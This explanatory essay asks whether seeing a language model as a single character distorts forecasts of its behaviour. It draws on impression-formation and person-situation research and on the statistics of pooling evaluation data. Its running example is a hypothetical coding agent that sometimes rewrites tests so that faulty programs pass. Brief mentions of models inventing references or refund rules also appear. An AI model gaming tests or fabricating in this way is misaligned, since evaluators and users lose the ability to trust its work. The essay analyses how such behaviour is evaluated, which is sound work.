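# Does seeing a language model as one agent distort predictions of how it will behave?

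## What the question asks and how a forecast can go wrong

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do AI agents, which write code, search the web or operate other software. Users and testers often try to predict what a model will do, such as whether it will invent a source or cheat on a task when nobody checks. In many of these predictions, they think of the model as one character with a name and a temperament, but the same model can behave quite differently when its instructions, role or setting change. The question is whether thinking of the model as one character makes predictions worse.

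### How a chatbot is made

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train the model to predict how an enormous number of documents continue, including books, news articles, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting text well requires understanding people. In one of their examples, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. After pre-training, a model can therefore write as a great many characters, but it is not yet an assistant because it completes text rather than following instructions, as the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

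The step from there to a chatbot is fairly small. Engineers format the input as a script between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues mention early work that got helpful answers just by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Post-training, the second stage, makes the result more dependable. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Then people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further training. The result is the Assistant, the chatbot's default persona. A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model can produce in text.

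A business that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the user does not see. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, counts system prompts among the guardrails that developers put around the finished model. A system prompt can also change the model's role, as in an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* where the developer tells the model to play a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists some behaviours as defaults that developers or users can override.

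At each step the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the software then draws one of them at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) shows ten replies from GPT-4 to a small logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa. Two replies opened with Clarissa and eight with Keira, although one of those eight later concluded that it was Clarissa and another that it was nobody. A user of an ordinary chat window would have seen only one of the ten replies, stated without qualification.

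That window strongly suggests a single speaker, with one name at the top and one reply at a time, in the first person. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted human-like behaviours in GPT-4o's conversations and plotted first-person pronouns separately because they so outnumbered the other signs of personhood. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the first-person wording in 2023, in a remark that FlowingData quotes from a New York Times report. He wanted ChatGPT's apologetic "I" replaced by a sentence saying that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests.

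Surface cues of this sort may matter less than their critics suppose. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight chatbot designs and found that a human-like writing style raised ratings of human-likeness more than a human name or photograph did, but the choice of design accounted for under 2% of the variance in the ratings. Human-likeness also differs from unity. A thermostat, for example, seems like one thing without seeming human. Psychologists call the degree to which a set of things looks like a single unit its entitativity.

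A model's use of "I" doesn't settle what the unit is, either. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, note that OpenAI's specification never defines what the first person refers to and that Anthropic's equivalent for Claude leaves the question open. They told five models that an identical copy was running elsewhere and asked whether that copy was the model itself. Fewer than 1% of replies were yes. After fine-tuning on 1,200 short dialogues in which "I" meant the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 70% of replies were yes. Forecasters can't rely on a model's statements about what counts as itself, because those statements are easy to change with training.

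### What a forecast can be about

"Will Claude cheat?" can mean several things. Below, "context" means everything surrounding a request: the system prompt, the conversation so far, the tools, the task and any other agents involved.

| Unit | What stays fixed | What can still differ | Example of a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply | The whole context | The random draw | This answer will contain an invented reference |
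| A conversation | System prompt, tools, everything said so far | What the user does next | It will give way if the user keeps insisting |
| A model with a given prompt | Parameters and system prompt | Users and topics | This shop's help bot will promise refunds it cannot give |
| A model version | Parameters | Prompts, roles, tools, tasks | This version will tamper with tests when it writes code |
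| A product line | Brand and developer | Successive versions | Claude will refuse |
| AI in general | Very little | Developers as well | Chatbots tell people what they want to hear |

Names and models do not always match. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some risky topics. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A user who judged "Fable 5" by its answers to computer security questions may therefore have been judging Opus 4.8. Anthropic also offered the model behind Fable 5 under a second name, Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

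AI agents are even harder to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap models. One of these AIs authorises a connection through a defence contractor's network. The user thinks of them all as one assistant doing one job, but that description is nearly useless to a lawyer looking for the culprit or an evaluator trying to predict whether it will happen again.

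The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman propose choosing the unit whose behaviour a fairly simple set of beliefs and desires predicts well, as described in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026). Goldstein and Lederman conclude that the model as a whole fails this test. The essay *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* treats the single chat as the unit and assumes no self that lasts from one chat to the next.

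Ordinary users often judge a product line as a whole. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, starts from the experience of reading an unfamiliar text and finding it "so Claude", and suggests that people may be noticing a real regularity in how Claude models conduct a conversation. Loi has not tested this, and says a proper test would have to specify which version or product family the samples come from. Even if the regularity is real, recognising a model's manner of answering questions would not tell anyone how often it cheats.

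### Two views of a model

The single-character view is the assumption that a language model has one set of traits that shows in every context. The distribution view is the assumption that it has a spread of behaviours that depends on persona and context. Few people would hold either view in its pure form. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, for example, includes both a default character and many others that the language model can take on.

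For forecasting, the disagreement is about how much the rate of a countable behaviour, such as cheating, varies between contexts. This between-context variance is the average squared difference between the model's rate in each context and its average rate across contexts, with common contexts weighing more. Someone who holds the single-character view takes the variance to be near zero. If that is right, a run in one context is as informative about a second context as about the first, so it makes sense to pool all the evidence, which means using behaviour seen in some contexts to predict behaviour in others. Someone who holds the distribution view thinks the variance may be large, in which case a run is mostly informative about the context it came from.

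Variation from run to run is different from variation between contexts. A model that cheats at random in 5% of runs in every context is unpredictable on any given run, but its between-context variance is zero, so the single-character view fits it perfectly.

### When pooling fails and when it helps

Suppose an agent writes programs and sometimes cheats by rewriting the tests so that a faulty program passes. It works in ten equally common contexts. In nine of them, it cheats in 1% of runs. In the tenth, where a mistake in the tests prevents any correct program from passing, it cheats in 60%. The true average is (9 × 1% + 60%) / 10 = 6.9%. An evaluator who pooled results from only the first nine contexts would forecast 10 cheating runs per 1,000, but the expected number across all ten contexts is 69.

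Squared error is a standard way to score such forecasts. A run counts as 1 if the model cheats and 0 if it doesn't, and the error is the squared difference between that number and the forecast probability. Even a forecaster who knows the true rate of cheating in every context will have some error, because nobody can tell which particular runs will involve cheating. A forecast should therefore be judged by how much its error exceeds that forecaster's. This excess is the squared difference between the forecast and each context's true rate, averaged over the contexts.

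- For a flat forecast of 1%, the gap is zero in nine contexts and 0.59 in the tenth. The excess is 0.59² / 10 = 0.0348.
- For a flat forecast of 6.9%, the gap is 0.059 in nine contexts and 0.531 in the tenth. The excess is (9 × 0.059² + 0.531²) / 10 = 0.0313.

The second figure is the between-context variance, so getting the average exactly right removes only a tenth of the excess error. The rest comes from forecasting the same number for contexts that differ, so choosing a different single number can't remove it.

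The evaluator could not have seen the problem in the first nine contexts, because their rates were identical and the variance among them was zero. An evaluator with the distribution view would have seen the same data and might well not have known that the tenth context was special, but would have hesitated to apply the 1% rate to it. The size of the error also depends on the assumption that the contexts are equally common. If the tenth made up only 1% of use, the average would be 1.6%, and the pooled forecast would miss by 6 cheats per 1,000 runs instead of 59.

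In the opposite case, the true rates all lie between 4% and 6%, and the evaluator tries each of ten contexts 20 times. With 20 runs, an observed rate can only be 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, and by luck alone more than a third of the contexts will show no cheating at all. The typical sampling error for a single context is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 20), or about 5 points. An evaluator who took each context's figure at face value would report that some contexts are free of cheating and others have worryingly high rates, when the true rates hardly differ. Pooling all 200 runs cuts the sampling error to about 1.5 points, while ignoring the real differences between contexts adds an error of at most 1 point, so the pooled forecast's squared error is about one-seventh as large.

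Partial pooling is a statistical compromise that sets the forecast for each context between its own observed rate and the overall average. If the average is known, the best weight for the context's own rate is the between-context variance divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. With 20 runs in each context, including the tenth, this weight is about 95% in the first example and at most 4% in the second. Which view predicts better therefore depends on how much the model's behavior actually varies between contexts and how many runs are available.

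### Three errors to keep apart

A forecaster can get the average wrong. The evaluator who said 1% when the truth was 6.9% did so because of the contexts they chose to test. If they had tested all ten, they would have got the average right while still thinking of the model as one character.

Another forecaster may get the average right but expect too little variation, as in the flat forecast of 6.9%. This is the error we would most directly expect from the single-character view. It is easy to miss because the forecast looks excellent to anyone who checks only the total number of cheats. The distribution view leads a forecaster to expect variation, but this helps only if they also have some idea of which contexts matter. A forecaster who assigns the 60% to the wrong context and 1% to all the others has the right average and the right amount of spread, but an excess error of 0.0696, twice that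 of the flat 1% forecast.

A forecaster is overconfident when the range they put around a number is too narrow. If the evaluator ran each of the nine contexts 100 times and saw 9 cheats in 900 runs, the usual formula would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.9%. That interval is sound for those nine contexts but far too narrow for the agent in general, because the formula accounts for chance variation between runs but not for contexts the evaluator never tried. More runs in the same nine contexts would narrow the interval further around the wrong value.

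### What a direct test needs

To test whether seeing a model as one agent causes any of these errors, an experimenter would need to randomly assign people to read one of two descriptions of the same model, ask them to forecast its behaviour, and compare their forecasts with what it then did. One description would present the model as a single character, and the other as a system whose behaviour depends on its role and setting. Both should make the model sound equally human, capable and friendly, and give the same evidence of its past behaviour. Otherwise, a difference in the forecasts could come from how friendly or capable the model sounds.

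The forecasts have to be probabilities for named contexts, with a range around each, because a single rating of trustworthiness cannot separate the three errors. The contexts should include some where the model's behaviour shifts and some where it stays the same, since a test with only shifts would favour the distribution view by design. The record also needs enough runs to keep sampling error small. Hao and Ho drew 64 replies per scenario for each model they tested, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points when the true rate is 50% and just under 3 when it is 5%.

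No published experiment seems to meet all these conditions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) comes fairly close to meeting the first half of them. It showed people videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, but it measured which mental capacities people attributed to the models and how much they relied on one when answering factual questions. Swoopes and colleagues varied something closer to whether a model seems like one agent, by showing people either one reply or ten replies to the same question. Ratings of trust and human-likeness did not differ significantly, but with nineteen participants spread over four questions, this is weak evidence that the number of replies has no effect. Participants also did not have to predict what the model would do next.

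## How people form one impression of a person or a group

Psychologists have run similar experiments on people and groups. They attribute the same set of acts either to one person or to several, then compare the resulting judgements. They are studying impression formation, which is how people combine the acts they observe into a judgement of what someone is like. They seldom check whether the judgement is right, and often they can't, because the person in the experiment doesn't exist.

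### Asch's lists of adjectives

For *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Solomon Asch read lists of adjectives aloud to college students, told them the words described one person and asked for a short sketch. One list was "energetic, assured, talkative, cold, ironical, inquisitive, persuasive." One student described a man who impresses people at first, until they see the arrogance underneath. Another supposed that the man had married a woman who would help him get ahead. Asch counted over 1,000 subjects across his experiments, and none of them simply repeated the list.

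In the best-known experiment, by Asch, 90 students heard a person described as "intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious", and 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". They then chose which word in each of several pairs of opposites better suited the person. In the warm group 91% chose "generous", while a large majority of the cold group chose "ungenerous". Majorities in the two groups also chose opposite words for happiness, humour and popularity. Judgements of honesty, reliability and strength hardly differed, so "warm" had not improved every part of the impression. When Asch used "polite" and "blunt" instead of "warm" and "cold", the impressions differed much less, though only 45 students took part in that comparison.

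Asch also read 56 students only the other six adjectives, leaving out "warm" or "cold". Although they had no information about the person's warmth, 23 chose "warm" from the list of opposites and the rest chose "cold". Each group's other choices resembled those of the students who had heard the corresponding word.

Asch concluded that people combine a person's traits into a whole, in which a few central traits determine how they interpret the rest. He asked 30 students whether "witty" meant the same thing in a warm person and a cold one, and all 30 said it did not. One explained that the warm person laughs with the audience and the cold one laughs at somebody. Asch rejected the explanation that people add the traits up, perhaps with a general liking or dislike that shifts them all, because the meaning of a trait seemed to depend on the person's other traits.

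The order of the words also mattered. Asch read "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" to 34 students and the same words in reverse to 24 others. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, and most of the second described someone whose problems held back his abilities. Asch thought the first words set a direction for the impression, and people interpreted the later words to fit it. Not everyone was affected. When another 24 students heard both versions, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it had not. Some of the 10 said this because they had waited for the end of the list before forming an impression.

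Asch also looked at how people handle a trait that doesn't fit the others. He put "evasive" at the end of a list of good traits. Some students played it down or dropped it, but for others it overturned their whole impression. He argued that such a trait is puzzling only because we expect the list to describe one unified person: "Without the assumption of a unitary person there would be just different traits."

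In another experiment, 52 students heard one man described as "intelligent, industrious, impulsive" and another as "critical, stubborn, envious." Asch then told them that the two were the same man. Thirty-two had difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 students who had heard all six words as one description from the start. One student applied the first three traits to the man's work and the last three to his social life, and so expected the same man to behave differently in different settings. People who assume a single character can therefore still predict different behavior in different contexts, although predicting the same behavior may be easier.

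Kelley (1950), in *Warm-Cold Variable in First Impressions*, tested the words "warm" and "cold" on students meeting a real stranger. He mentioned that early repeats of Asch's experiment had closely matched the original data, but also that the psychologist Abraham Luchins had criticised the method as artificial. The criticism has some force, because Asch told his students that the words belonged to one person and asked them to describe that person, so he was partly asking for a unified description.

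The best modern check is a preregistered online replication with 1,023 participants, which Nauts and colleagues (2014) published under Asch's own title, *Forming Impressions of Personality*. They measured how positive each written sketch was by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. Sketches of the warm person averaged 3.24 and those of the cold person 1.77, while replacing "polite" with "blunt" made no detectable difference. They found no support for the idea that warmth matters more than anything else, a lesson many textbooks draw from Asch although he never claimed it. Only 19.5% of those who read the warm list ranked "warm" as the most important word, while 55.3% chose "intelligent".

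Almost everyone in the replication formed a unified picture, and many invented details such as an occupation. That analysis was exploratory, and Nauts and colleagues did not rerun Asch's experiment on the order of traits. They also note that psychologists lost interest in Asch's idea of a structured whole partly because simpler explanations could account for his data. The evidence that people form one picture from separate traits is therefore stronger than the evidence for Asch's account of how they do it.

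### What makes several people look like one thing

Asch suspected that people might form impressions of groups in a similar way, but a group first has to look like a unit. Donald Campbell coined the word entitativity for this quality in 1958. According to *A Group By Any Other Name* (Hamilton, Sherman and Castelli, 2002), he drew on research into how the eye groups separate shapes and suggested that people look like a unit when they are close together, resemble one another, or share a common fate, meaning that they move together and the same things happen to them. Campbell had no data of his own on whether people judging a group use these cues.

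In *Varieties of groups and the perception of group entitativity*, Lickel, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) asked people in the United States and Poland how much each of 40 collections of people, from a family to a queue at a bank, counted as a group. In one analysis, the average ratings on a nine-point scale were 6.79 for intimate groups such as families and close friends, 6.34 for groups with a task, such as juries, 4.66 for loose associations such as people who like classical music, 4.47 for social categories such as women or Americans, and 2.31 for gatherings such as people at a bus stop.

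Groups tended to get higher ratings when their members were similar and shared a common fate, as Campbell had proposed. Ratings also tended to be higher when members interacted more, shared goals and the group mattered more to them. The group's size, the length of its history and the ease of joining or leaving it were almost unrelated to the ratings. These are correlations across 40 familiar groups, so they cannot show which cue would make an unfamiliar collection look like a unit.

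### Why one person gets a stronger judgement than a group

Hamilton and Sherman (1996), in *Perceiving Persons and Groups*, reviewed evidence that people reach different conclusions about a person and a group even when they learn of exactly the same acts. They proposed that the difference comes from an expectation. We take it for granted that a person is a coherent unit and expect less coherence from a group. Susskind, Maurer and colleagues, in *Perceiving Individuals and Groups* (1999), set out what should follow when someone expects unity:

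- The perceiver infers traits while the information is still coming in. Psychologists call this an on-line judgement. Someone who makes one can later just report it, while someone who hasn't must think back over the acts and work out an answer.
- They expect the traits to show in other situations and at other times, and use them to predict what the person will do.
- They connect the separate acts into one organised impression, which makes the acts easier to remember.
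- When an act contradicts the impression, they look for a reason.

All four should happen less with a group. An experiment by Manis and Paskewitz (1987), cited by Susskind and colleagues, gave an early sign of this. People gave more weight to early information when they judged an individual, and to recent information when they judged a group. We would expect this if people settle on a view of a person as they go along but judge a group from whatever they can still remember.

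Susskind and colleagues tested the theory more directly. They had 141 students read about sixteen acts, such as winning a chess tournament or doing 100 sit-ups before bed. Four acts suggested each of four traits: intelligence, athleticism, sociability and political activism. Some students read that one man had done all sixteen acts. Others read that sixteen people had done one each, and that these people were either close friends or students picked at random from a university.

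| Average result | One man | Close friends | Random students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen as an integrated unit (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Strength of the four traits (1 to 7) | 5.98 | 5.29 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in the trait ratings (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 5.23 | 4.21 |
| Seconds taken to answer | 4.74 | 6.16 | 6.16 |
| Acts recalled, out of 16 | 5.72 | 5.09 | 4.26 |

Students judged the one man to have stronger traits and answered more quickly about him, as the theory predicts. The results for confidence are less clear, because the difference between the man and the close friends was not statistically significant. The overall differences in recall fell just short of significance. The close friends were also supposed to seem more like a unit than the random students, but they didn't.

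Perceived unity seemed to explain part of the effect. Whether students had read about a man, friends or strangers accounted for 36% of the variation in their trait ratings, but only 17% once the researchers controlled for how unified the target seemed. The same adjustment reduced the figure for confidence from 24% to 16% and left the figure for speed unchanged. But the students rated unity last, after rating the traits, so some may have decided that the man was a coherent unit because they had just given him four strong traits.

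The stronger ratings are not necessarily a mistake either. A careful statistician would probably also have given a higher score to one man who performed four athletic acts than to a group of sixteen in which four members performed one each. The man's four acts are good evidence that he is athletic, but the group's score was meant to be an average, and the athleticism of the other twelve members is unknown.

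A second experiment, with 133 students, tested how people handle contradictions. Each student read that a person or a group was, for instance, unintelligent, and then wrote endings for nine sentences, each describing an act. Three of the acts, such as winning a chess tournament, didn't fit the description. An ending like "because his opponent was sick" counted as an explanation, while "at the student union" only added a detail. When the sentences described one person, students explained 40% of the acts that fitted and 46% of those that didn't. For a group, the figures were 40% and 36%. This is the predicted pattern, but the effect is small, and the test comparing the person with the group narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

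### Changing the expectation

A person and a group differ in more than expected unity, so testing the theory requires experiments that hold the target fixed and change how people think about it. In *On-line and memory-based aspects of individual and group target judgments*, McConnell, Sherman and Hamilton (1994) varied the instructions given to participants who read sentences about the acts of a person or a group. When asked to form an impression, participants judged both kinds of target as they read. When asked to attend to how comprehensible the sentences were, participants judged both later, from memory. The difference between person and group appeared when the instructions encouraged neither way of judging.

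In 1997 the same three psychologists studied the expectation itself. Susskind and colleagues summarise the two papers together as showing that when instructions gave people the same expectations about a person and a group, or made them process the information in the same way, the results for the two became equivalent. This suggests that the results depend on how unified people expect the target to be, not on how many bodies it has, so the finding may be useful for understanding how people see language models, which have no bodies.

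Both papers used a test in which one kind of judgement is demonstrably wrong. Participants read about many acts by one target and fewer by another, with the same proportion of good to bad acts for each. The less common kind of act stands out when the target with fewer acts does it, and people who judge from memory tend to overestimate how often that happened. In the studies that Susskind and colleagues review, people made this error, called an illusory correlation, about groups but not about individuals. Expecting unity therefore went with more accurate judgements, at least of acts that participants had already read about. Participants did not have to predict new acts.

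People can also infer a group's traits without expecting the group to be very unified. In later experiments, participants who read about groups acting together spontaneously inferred traits about as readily as they did for individuals, even when the groups were loosely knit. Expected unity probably still affects how strongly and how soon people infer a trait.

### When a trait passes from one member to another

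Crawford, Sherman and Hamilton (2002), in *Perceived entitativity, stereotype formation and the interchangeability of group members*, ran three experiments on whether people who learn that one member of a group did something lazy expect the other members to be lazy. They used an indirect measure called savings in relearning. Participants first see photographs of people, each with a sentence about something that person did, and later memorise pairs of photographs and trait words. Someone who has already connected a face with laziness will find it easier to learn that face paired with the word "lazy". If the word is also easier to learn with the face of another group member, who did nothing lazy, the participant has connected the trait with that member too.

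Crawford and colleagues found that participants attributed one member's traits to the others more strongly when the group seemed unified. But participants inferred less about the member who had done the act than they did when the group was loose or when they saw only a collection of individuals.

This can be reconciled with Hamilton and Sherman's claim that people draw stronger trait inferences about more unified targets, if people attach the trait to whatever they treat as the unit. They would then attach laziness to the lazy person in a loose collection but to the whole group in a tight one, where that person matters mainly as an example of the group and any other member would serve nearly as well. The measure records how easily people learn word-face pairs, so it doesn't show how likely participants thought another member was to do something lazy.

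### Predictions for a language model

None of these experiments involved a language model, so the claims that follow about models are predictions. A model's conversations are separate runs that usually have no contact with one another. In this they are more like Lickel's bus queue than a family, although they also share a style, and an update changes all of them at once. But most users encounter a model as one name and one voice, and probably expect about as much unity from it as from a person.

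If people see a language model as one agent, they will probably form an impression of it as they read, after only a few replies. They will probably also rate its traits more strongly, and perhaps more confidently, than people who think the same replies came from many separate systems. Whether this is an error depends on the system prompts behind the replies. Sixteen replies under one prompt are rather like sixteen acts by one person, but if prompts greatly change what the model does, replies under sixteen different prompts may be more like one act each by sixteen people.

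Professional evaluators may be less prone to this, depending on their task. Someone who checks each transcript for one specified behaviour has little need to form an impression. By the logic of McConnell's 1994 experiments, asking the same evaluator to describe the model's character should lead them to form on-line judgements again, even if they think of the model as a spread of behaviours.

#### Early encounters

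People who see a single character can be expected to give too much weight to whatever they saw first. The agent in the earlier example cheats in 1% of runs in nine contexts and 60% in a tenth, so its true average is 6.9%. Suppose an evaluator learns the exact rate in one context at a time and gives each new context 80% of the weight of the one before, a figure invented for illustration.

If the troublesome context comes last, it gets 3% of the total weight and the evaluator's estimate is 2.8%. If it comes first, it gets 22% of the weight and the estimate is 14.2%. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the first estimate is less than half the true rate of cheating and the second is about twice the true rate. Seeing the model as a group would not necessarily help. If the results of Manis and Paskewitz carry over, people who see a group should overweight what they saw last, so they would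 overestimate cheating when the troublesome context comes last and underestimate it when that context comes first.

#### Exceptions

People who see someone as having one character do not always ignore behavior that doesn't fit it. Some of Asch's students ignored the trait "evasive", but others rebuilt their whole impression around it. Hamilton and Sherman's theory predicts that people will look for a reason for the inconsistency, and they may arrive at a good explanation or a bad one.

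An evaluator who thinks the agent is honest and then catches it cheating in the tenth context may trace the cheating to the mistake in the tests, and then they know exactly where to expect more. Or they may blame a trick by the user and keep forecasting 1%. An evaluator who expected no consistency would be less puzzled and might never find the faulty tests, so on this point the single-character view could produce the better forecast.

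#### Transfer between contexts

A customer catches a shop's help bot inventing a refund rule, then learns that a legal research tool runs on the same model. The more unified the model seems, the more strongly the customer should expect the legal tool to invent things too. The results of Crawford and colleagues allow a finer prediction, if we treat each deployment as a member of a group:

| How the customer sees the deployments | Judgement of the help bot | Expectation for the legal tool |
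|---|---|---|
| One character in two jobs | Strong | Strong |
| Members of a tight group | Weaker | Strong |
| Loosely related products | Strong | Weak |

An experimenter who asked only about the legal tool could not tell the customer in the top row from the one in the middle. Also asking about the help bot would distinguish them.

Faulty memory could also lead people to attribute one individual's traits to another. In an experiment that Hamilton and colleagues describe, people saw 60 faces with labels such as "French", "Presbyterian" and "jury member", and later had to match the labels to the faces. They were far more likely to misremember a French person as a Presbyterian, which is also a social category, than as a jury member. A user may likewise remember that a chatbot invented a reference but blame the wrong chatbot.

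#### Two names for one model

Asch's experiment with the divided list suggests a test that AI companies have more or less set up already. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are one model with different safeguards. People who form separate impressions of the two and then learn that the model is the same should find it hard to form a single impression, and harder than people who knew from the start. A few may keep one impression for Fable and another for Mythos, as Asch's student kept one set of traits for the man's working hours and the other for his social life. That would be a sensible way to predict responses to requests that the safeguards affect.

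## How well judgements of character predict what people do

Predicting behaviour from a single character should be easiest with people, because a person has one body and one continuous memory, and we use trait words mainly to describe people. If judgements of character predict people's behaviour poorly, a forecaster who relies on them for a language model needs a reason to think that models behave more consistently than people do.

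Psychologists spent more than two decades debating whether people's character or their circumstances matter more to what they do, which is known as the person-situation debate. Much of the evidence consists of correlations between how people behave in one situation and how they behave in another. A correlation of 1 means the first predicts the second perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict it.

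### Honesty in two situations

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied children's character from 1924 to 1929, according to Biola University's *Hugh Hartshorne*. In one of their written tests, children judged whether it was their duty to tell the teacher about a mark higher than they deserved. But Hartshorne and May (1927), in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, did not assume that children who knew the right answer would act on it. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they gave about 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal with no apparent risk of being caught. For example, some children marked their own tests with the answers in front of them, and some handled coins they could have kept.

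On average, a child's honesty in one of these situations correlated at only about 0.2 with the same child's honesty in another. According to Macmillan's *The Social-Cognitive Approach*, knowing whether a child had cheated on a test was almost no use in predicting whether that child would steal money. Suppose Ann cheated less than Beth on the test. If honesty scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means a 56% chance that Ann will also be more honest with money, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

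Walter Mischel reviewed this study and several others in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the book that started the debate. The psychologist William Fleeson recounts in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that the correlations between people's behaviour in one situation and in another were never higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 raises the chance of ranking Ann and Beth correctly to 63%. Mischel later wrote that researchers had been "looking in the wrong places" for the coherence of personality, because they assumed that people would rank in the same order from one situation to the next.

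### How much consistency people expect

In *The Psychometrics of Everyday Life* (1986), Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett asked participants how likely it is that someone who is more honest or friendlier than another person on one occasion will be so again on the next. The answers averaged close to 80%. That would be right if the correlation between occasions were about 0.8, but the measured correlations for such behaviour are closer to 0.2. Participants were much more accurate about abilities such as spelling, where they had seen plenty of clear-cut results. They also seemed to understand that an average over many occasions is a better guide to ability than a single performance, but they hardly applied this idea to friendliness or honesty.

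Seymour Epstein and Laura Teraspulsky found people's judgements more accurate in a study the same year. They gave people 21 pairs of behaviours, such as keeping a neat desk and taking thorough class notes, and asked how closely the two behaviours in each pair were related. Earlier field studies had measured the actual correlations, which ranged from zero to 0.73. People's average estimates correlated with the measured figures at 0.96 for conscientiousness, 0.82 for friendliness and 0.57 for extraversion.

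Semin and Krahé (1988), in *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, suspected that people could do this just by knowing what the words mean. They asked 60 students to rate only how similar in meaning the two descriptions in each pair were. These ratings correlated with the measured figures at 0.86, 0.68 and 0.61, which was nearly as good overall and slightly better for extraversion.

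Epstein and Teraspulsky's participants also expected behaviours to be more closely related over a month than over a day. Semin and Krahé call this a misunderstanding of statistics, which seems harsh. Averaging over many days reduces chance variation, so two related behaviours will usually correlate more strongly over a month.

The two results from 1986 are compatible. Someone who overestimated every correlation by the same amount would still put the pairs in the right order, and so score perfectly on Epstein and Teraspulsky's measure. People may know which behaviours tend to go together but still greatly overestimate how well behaviour on one occasion predicts behaviour on the next.

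People are similarly overconfident when they predict what a particular person will do. *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies in which students predicted which of two responses a specific fellow student would give in various situations, and said how likely each prediction was to be right. The predictions were then checked against the other student's own responses. Some students predicted the responses of a stranger they had just interviewed and others those of a roommate, and both groups overestimated their accuracy, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15% across more than 10,000 judgements in this and a companion project, which also included people's predictions about themselves, so a student who felt 75% sure would typically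 have been right 60 to 65% of the time.

Dunning and colleagues found that students made the largest errors when they felt very sure, and when they predicted that someone would do the opposite of what most people did. In the second case, they trusted their impression of the person over what they could have known about the situation, which was often the better guide.

A person's situation can be a good guide to what they will do. In a 1969 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. A forecaster who knew only whether each participant was alone could have predicted what most of them did.

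Rates measured in one situation may not hold in another, either. In 219 video recordings of aggression in public places, at least one bystander intervened about 91% of the time. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than 4 of them intervened. A forecaster who had learned from laboratory studies that people rarely help when others are present would have badly underestimated a victim's chance of getting any help in the street.

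### The reply: averages are predictable

Epstein answered Mischel in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), which showed that averages of a person's behaviour over many occasions are far more predictable than single acts. This is a statistical effect described by the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists had known since early in the twentieth century.

Suppose people's scores for single acts have a variance of 1 and any two acts by the same person correlate at 0.2. Then 0.2 of the variance comes from lasting differences between people, and the other 0.8 from whatever changes from act to act. Averaging 25 acts leaves the lasting part at 0.2 but shrinks the changeable part to 0.8 / 25 = 0.032. Lasting differences therefore account for 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.032), or about 0.86, of the variance in these averages. This share is called the reliability of the averages. In general, if single acts correlate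 at r, an average of k acts has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is also the expected correlation between two such averages.

One act still explains only 0.2², or 4%, of the variance in another act. Averaging the evidence helps with this too, but much less:

| Acts averaged | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one new act | Variance explained in one new act |
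|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 19% |

Even a forecaster who knew someone's true average exactly could explain only 20% of the variance in a single new act, because the other 80% does not depend on the average. Mischel and Epstein could both be right about the data, since they were mostly discussing different columns of this table.

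Some defenders of traits also denied that a correlation of 0.4 is small. The psychologist David Funder, in W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, points out that it can mean predicting correctly 70% of the time when guessing would be right half the time. This figure comes from adding half the correlation to 50%, and it is exact if the trait and the outcome each have two equally common values. For graded scores on a bell curve, the equivalent figure is the 63% given earlier. Either level of accuracy would help an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants.

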